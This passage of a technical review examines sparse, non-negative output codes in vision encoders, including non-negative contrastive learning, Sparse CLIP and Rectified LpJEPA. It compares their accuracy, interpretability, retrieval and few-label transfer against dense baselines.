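Instability does limit what can move from one dictionary to another. After someone retrains the SAE, a rule that refers to entry 512 is meaningless, and the closest direction in the new dictionary may have a different effect. The engineer has to refit the rule or check each pair as Li did. Anyone who named the old entries also has to check whether the names still apply.

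The more serious risk is that a particular dictionary lacks an entry that a task needs. If a third of its entries appear in no other run, other runs must contain entries that it lacks, and one of those might have made a task possible with 25 labels. Combining several dictionaries would reduce this risk and should require only modestly more labels. Going from one dictionary of 33,000 entries to nine of that size would raise the logarithmic factor in Ng's guarantee for L1 readouts by about a fifth, although the guarantee is a rough guide.

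None of these studies fitted readouts for the same new task on dictionaries trained from several seeds. Unstable entries would be an obstacle to reuse if accuracy with a few dozen labels varied widely between seeds. If accuracy stayed the same while the readouts chose different entries, the task would not depend on finding one correct set of components.

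## Vision encoders trained to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an already trained network, so it can miss directions that the network uses. An alternative is to train the vision network so that its own output is sparse. The entries of that output are then the network's components by design, and there is no reconstruction step that could lose information. But requiring sparsity may make the network itself worse.

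### Why non-negative codes have preferred axes

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops, and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. For an image $x$, a second version $x^+$ and other images $x_i^-$, a common loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right)}{\exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right) + \sum_i \exp\left(f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)\right)}.$$

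This loss depends only on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that training therefore does nothing to tie a property to a single unit. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the vector of one view of an image from that of another, can leave the vectors even less constrained. According to *Social-JEPA* (2026), once prediction is perfect, applying any invertible linear map to the vectors keeps the loss at zero if the predictor changes to match.

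Wang and colleagues address this by applying a ReLU to the network's output, so that no entry can be negative. Suppose two images have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating them by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), and the second vector now has a negative entry. Swapping the two units is the only rotation or reflection that changes the vectors and keeps both non-negative. If the vectors were (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), however, they could rotate by up to 24 degrees in either direction and stay non-negative. The constraint therefore fixes the axes only if some images' vectors lie exactly on them.

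The uniqueness theorem of Wang and colleagues has a condition of this kind. It assumes that images belong to hidden groups, that the two versions of a photograph come from the same group, and that every group has at least one image that belongs to no other group. Under these assumptions, the non-negative code that minimizes a closely related loss is unique up to reordering and rescaling, and it has one entry per group. The entry for group $c$ is $P(c \mid x)/\sqrt{P(c)}$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to the group divided by the square root of the group's frequency.

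Requiring non-negative entries also makes the code sparse. The codes of different photographs should have a dot product near zero, and there are no negative terms to cancel the positive ones. So the network has to give unrelated images different active units.

But the theorem guarantees a unit for each group, not for each property. If the toy world's four images are four equally common groups, the best code for a red circle is 2, 0, 0, 0. This is the combination code multiplied by two, and it has no colour unit to reuse in a new task.

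### The same width with and without the constraint

Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, to train networks with and without the constraint. They then trained linear readouts on all 2,048 of each network's output units or on a quarter of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Units kept | Ordinary code | Non-negative code |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
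| 512 with the highest average activation | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| 512 chosen at random | 66.2 | 64.3 |

The ordinary code spreads each property over many units, so it hardly matters which ones remain. The non-negative code concentrates its information, so it loses nothing if the right units remain but 4.6 points if they are chosen at random. At this scale, the non-negativity constraint did not reduce accuracy.

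The non-negative code also helped when labels were unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared the same two kinds of code on ImageNet-100. With correct labels, the non-negative code reached 66.7% accuracy and the ordinary one 66.8%. They then changed 90% of the training labels to random wrong classes, which still allows learning because the right label remains far more common than any single wrong one. The non-negative code reached 48.1% and the ordinary code 34.4%.

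This resembles the results of Warmuth and Ghosh and their colleagues, in which label noise puts rotation-invariant methods at a disadvantage. But a linear readout trained by plain gradient descent from zero weights is also rotation-invariant. With such a readout, the gain must come from how the constraint changed the distances between images, not from the axes.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the effect in small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features and 20 dimensions. The network that stored features in superposition did better without noise because it covered more features, but the network that gave each of 20 features its own dimension did better when the labels or inputs were noisy.

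### Sparse CLIP

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied the constraint to CLIP at a much larger scale. The team, mostly at Meta, added a ReLU after the final layer and made that layer 72 times wider, with 55,296 outputs instead of 768. They trained the model for about six passes over 2.2 billion image-text pairs. On average, about 365 entries (0.66%) are active per image, while the dense baseline uses all 768.

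In a second version, Sparse+, only 0.47% of entries are active, or about 260. It was trained with a lower cap on the logit scale, the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities before turning them into probabilities. The paper gives no full explanation for why this makes the code sparser.

In smaller runs on 15 million pairs, adding the ReLU at the original width lowered accuracy. Widening the layer raised accuracy, but only with the ReLU in place. Widening alone was unlikely to help, because each extra output would have been another weighted sum of the same inputs. Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and top-$k$ selection, which made the code very sparse from the start of training. Both gave lower accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

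The table compares the large models. Zero-shot classification matches images with class captions and uses no trained readout. All rows after the first are percentages.

| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active numbers per image | 768 | About 365 | About 260 |
| Zero-shot classification, average of six sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
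| Fine-grained classes, average of six sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Objects cut out of a scene | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse model's higher classification average depends on ImageNet-A. Over the other five sets, the dense model averages 76.6% and the sparse one 76.4%. The sparse model therefore loses almost no accuracy in classification, but it clearly loses accuracy in retrieval, and that loss grows with sparsity.

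Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparser code and the lower cap make the model concentrate on the main subject of an image. The captions in the retrieval test usually mention several subjects. The sparse models' better results on cut-out objects fit this explanation, since each of those images has one main subject. The team did not test the explanation directly.

A large language model could also reuse the sparse code. Qin and colleagues connected each frozen image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B through a small two-layer network and trained the combination to answer questions about images. On MMMU, a test with questions from many subjects, Sparse+ scored 41.7 and the dense encoder scored 39.6. On reading text in images, Sparse+ scored 48.5 and the dense encoder 48.9. On the other two tests, Sparse+ did about the same as the dense encoder or better.

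### Naming and editing the entries

Qin and colleagues measured interpretability with a score called Clarity, which is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images that activate an entry, averaged over entries. On ImageNet photographs, Sparse+ scored 0.559. The better of two publicly available SAEs for CLIP scored 0.521, and the baseline for the data set was 0.485.

The similarities come from another model, OpenAI's original CLIP, so an entry scores well if it groups images that CLIP's distributed embedding already places close together. An entry that responded to everything facing left could be perfectly consistent and still score near the baseline. An entry also needs only two activating images to count, so a very narrow one can score highly. The measure does not test whether people can describe an entry or predict when it will be active, so it shares the weaknesses of other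 automatic interpretability scores.

The text side of the model provides more direct evidence. Because images and captions share the same entries, the researchers could name an entry after the words that activated it most, chosen from a vocabulary of 98,619 words. In most cases the words matched the images. The "dog" entry, for example, responded to photographs, logos and the written word. Other entries were mixed, such as one for both dog roses and rose hips.

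Entries could also change meaning during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Anyone writing a rule that used this entry would have had to wait until training was over.

Qin and colleagues used the names to steer the question-answering model. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they set the entries most associated with the correct label to zero and raised those associated with another label, chosen at random. The model's answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Editing more entries, or raising them further, had a larger effect but also produced more corrupted answers, which they detected by their abnormal length. They settled on changing one or two entries.

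Steering, unlike a trained readout, requires knowing which entry goes with which word, so it depends on interpretability. But the text network matched entries to words automatically. Dense CLIP vectors can also be edited, as Trager and colleagues showed in experiments with particular items of clothing, and the steering test did not include a dense model for comparison.

### Rectified LpJEPA

CLIP needs captions, but a network can also learn a sparse code from images alone. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, trained one to produce outputs that follow a chosen sparse distribution. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the network's outputs for two versions of an image, after a ReLU. Let $y$ be a random draw from the chosen distribution and $c$ a random direction. Training minimises

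$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathcal{L}(c^\top z,\, c^\top y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathcal{L}(c^\top z',\, c^\top y)\right].$$

The first term makes the two versions agree. Giving every image the same vector would minimize this term, but the other two terms prevent that. For each direction, $\mathcal{L}$ projects a batch of outputs and a batch of random draws onto $c$, sorts both lists, and averages the squared differences. If the outputs project to 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6 and the draws to 0, 1.1 and 0.5, the sorted pairs differ by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so the loss is 0.02.

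The target distribution is a bell-shaped distribution with its negative values replaced by zero, so moving the bell's centre below zero makes more of the values zero. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, half the values are non-zero when the centre is 0, but only 2.3% are when it is −2. The trained networks followed this pattern broadly but not exactly. On ImageNet-100, the version centred on 0 had 73% of its entries active, rather than half.

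The closest dense method, LeJEPA, uses no ReLU and trains its outputs toward a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Rotation changes the sparse target but not this distribution, so training toward the sparse target favors particular axes. Both methods used the same ResNet-50 encoder, followed by a small network with 2,048 outputs.

On ImageNet-100, a linear readout of these outputs reached 79.5% accuracy with LeJEPA and 80.0% with the sparse version with 73% of its entries active. With about 1% active, or 20 numbers per image, the best result was 71.9%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell slowly as sparsity increased, then dropped sharply once about 95% of the entries were zero. That limit depends on the method, since non-negative contrastive learning reached 76.9% on ImageNet-100 with only 17 active numbers, one point less than SimCLR,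 its dense counterpart.

### Transfer with few labels

Kuang and colleagues also trained linear readouts for six other data sets, including textures, flowers, food and pets. In what they call the "1-shot" setting, they trained the readout on 1% of the training labels. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for three dense methods, each followed by its sparse counterpart. VICReg is another method that learns from pairs of versions of an image. "Encoder" means the features before the final small network, and "output" means the code after it. Only the output is trained to match the sparse target.

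| Method | Encoder, 1% of labels | Output, 1% of labels | Output, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 27.2 | 19.1 | 48.3 |
| Non-negative SimCLR | 25.5 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| VICReg | 25.2 | 14.3 | 31.8 |
| Non-negative VICReg | 27.0 | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| LeJEPA | 27.1 | 17.1 | 39.3 |
| Rectified LpJEPA, centre 0 | 27.1 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
| Rectified LpJEPA, centre −3 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 14.1 |

The sparse codes gave no consistent advantage with few labels. Dense SimCLR had the best average in every column. Rectified LpJEPA's small lead over LeJEPA with 1% of the labels could be due to chance, since each model was trained only once. With all the labels, moderate sparsity did help Rectified LpJEPA compared with LeJEPA.

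In the SimCLR results, the non-negative version lost only one point on ImageNet-100, the images it had learned from, but 15 points on the new data sets when the readout had all the labels. Its few active entries apparently kept the information that distinguishes the original classes but lost much of what other tasks need. All the methods also did better with encoder features than with their outputs, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would discard the sparse layer.

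This experiment comes close to the test the theory calls for, since it fixed the components in advance, kept the widths equal and used few labels. But it trained linear readouts with Adam and no penalty on the weights, and Adam does not favour sparse rules in the analysis by Warmuth and colleagues. A lasso readout might have shown an advantage for the sparse codes that these readouts could not.

### Losing the second object

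Kuang and colleagues started with a photograph of a tabby cat lying on a laptop and looked up the images with the most similar output codes. SimCLR's code returned a mixture of cats and laptops. Most of the sparse codes returned mainly cats, but the sparsest Rectified LpJEPA code returned almost only laptops. When they cropped the photograph to the cat, the same model returned cats.

They conclude that the two objects compete for a place in the code and that the information about the cat is not lost. The crop shows that the network can represent a cat, but not that the code for the whole scene still contains information about it. A readout for a new task receives only that code, and nobody can crop the image to the cat without already knowing that the cat matters. Training a cat detector on the codes of such scenes would settle whether they retain that information.

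This is a single example, but it fits the weaker retrieval results of Sparse CLIP. A code with few active entries may describe the main subject well but leave little room for anything else. That is a serious limitation for reuse because a later task may depend on something that was in the background during training.

### Width, memory and the missing control

The third drawback is size. Sparse CLIP's wider layer has about 42 million weights and makes the image network 14% larger. Training also compares all the vectors in a batch, which must be held in memory. At 16 bits per number, 32,000 image vectors take about 3.5 gigabytes if each has 55,296 numbers, compared with about 50 megabytes if each has 768. Qin and colleagues could not go beyond a 72-fold expansion on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory.

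Storage after training is much less of a problem, because only the active entries need saving. Each needs a value and a position, so 365 entries take as much space as 730 ordinary 16-bit numbers, slightly less than the dense vector's 768. Searching can also be faster. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, added a sparse code to a trained network and came very close to its full retrieval accuracy on ImageNet in much less time. *CSRv2* (2026) reports searches 300 times faster than with the original embeddings in a database of a million items.

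Sparse CLIP's extra width makes it hard to tell what its results show about interpretability. The large sparse model differs from its baseline in width, number of weights and sparsity, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether its gains come from the added weights or from sparsity. Their small runs without the ReLU do not settle this, because a wider linear layer cannot make much use of its extra weights. A fairer dense control would use the same 42 million weights in a non-linear layer that outputs 768 numbers. The small runs do show that the sparsity constraint lowers performance at CLIP's normal width, and that a wider layer can make up for the loss.

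The comparisons by Wang, Zhang and Kuang and their colleagues avoid this problem because the ordinary and non-negative codes have the same width. Interpretable axes may not need extra width. The method in *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) keeps the 768 dimensions of a trained CLIP, while the SAEs in the same study use 6,144.

Even at equal width, comparing two separately trained networks does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the networks also differ in what information they keep. Fitting a lasso readout to one trained sparse code and to a rotated copy of it would remove that difference.
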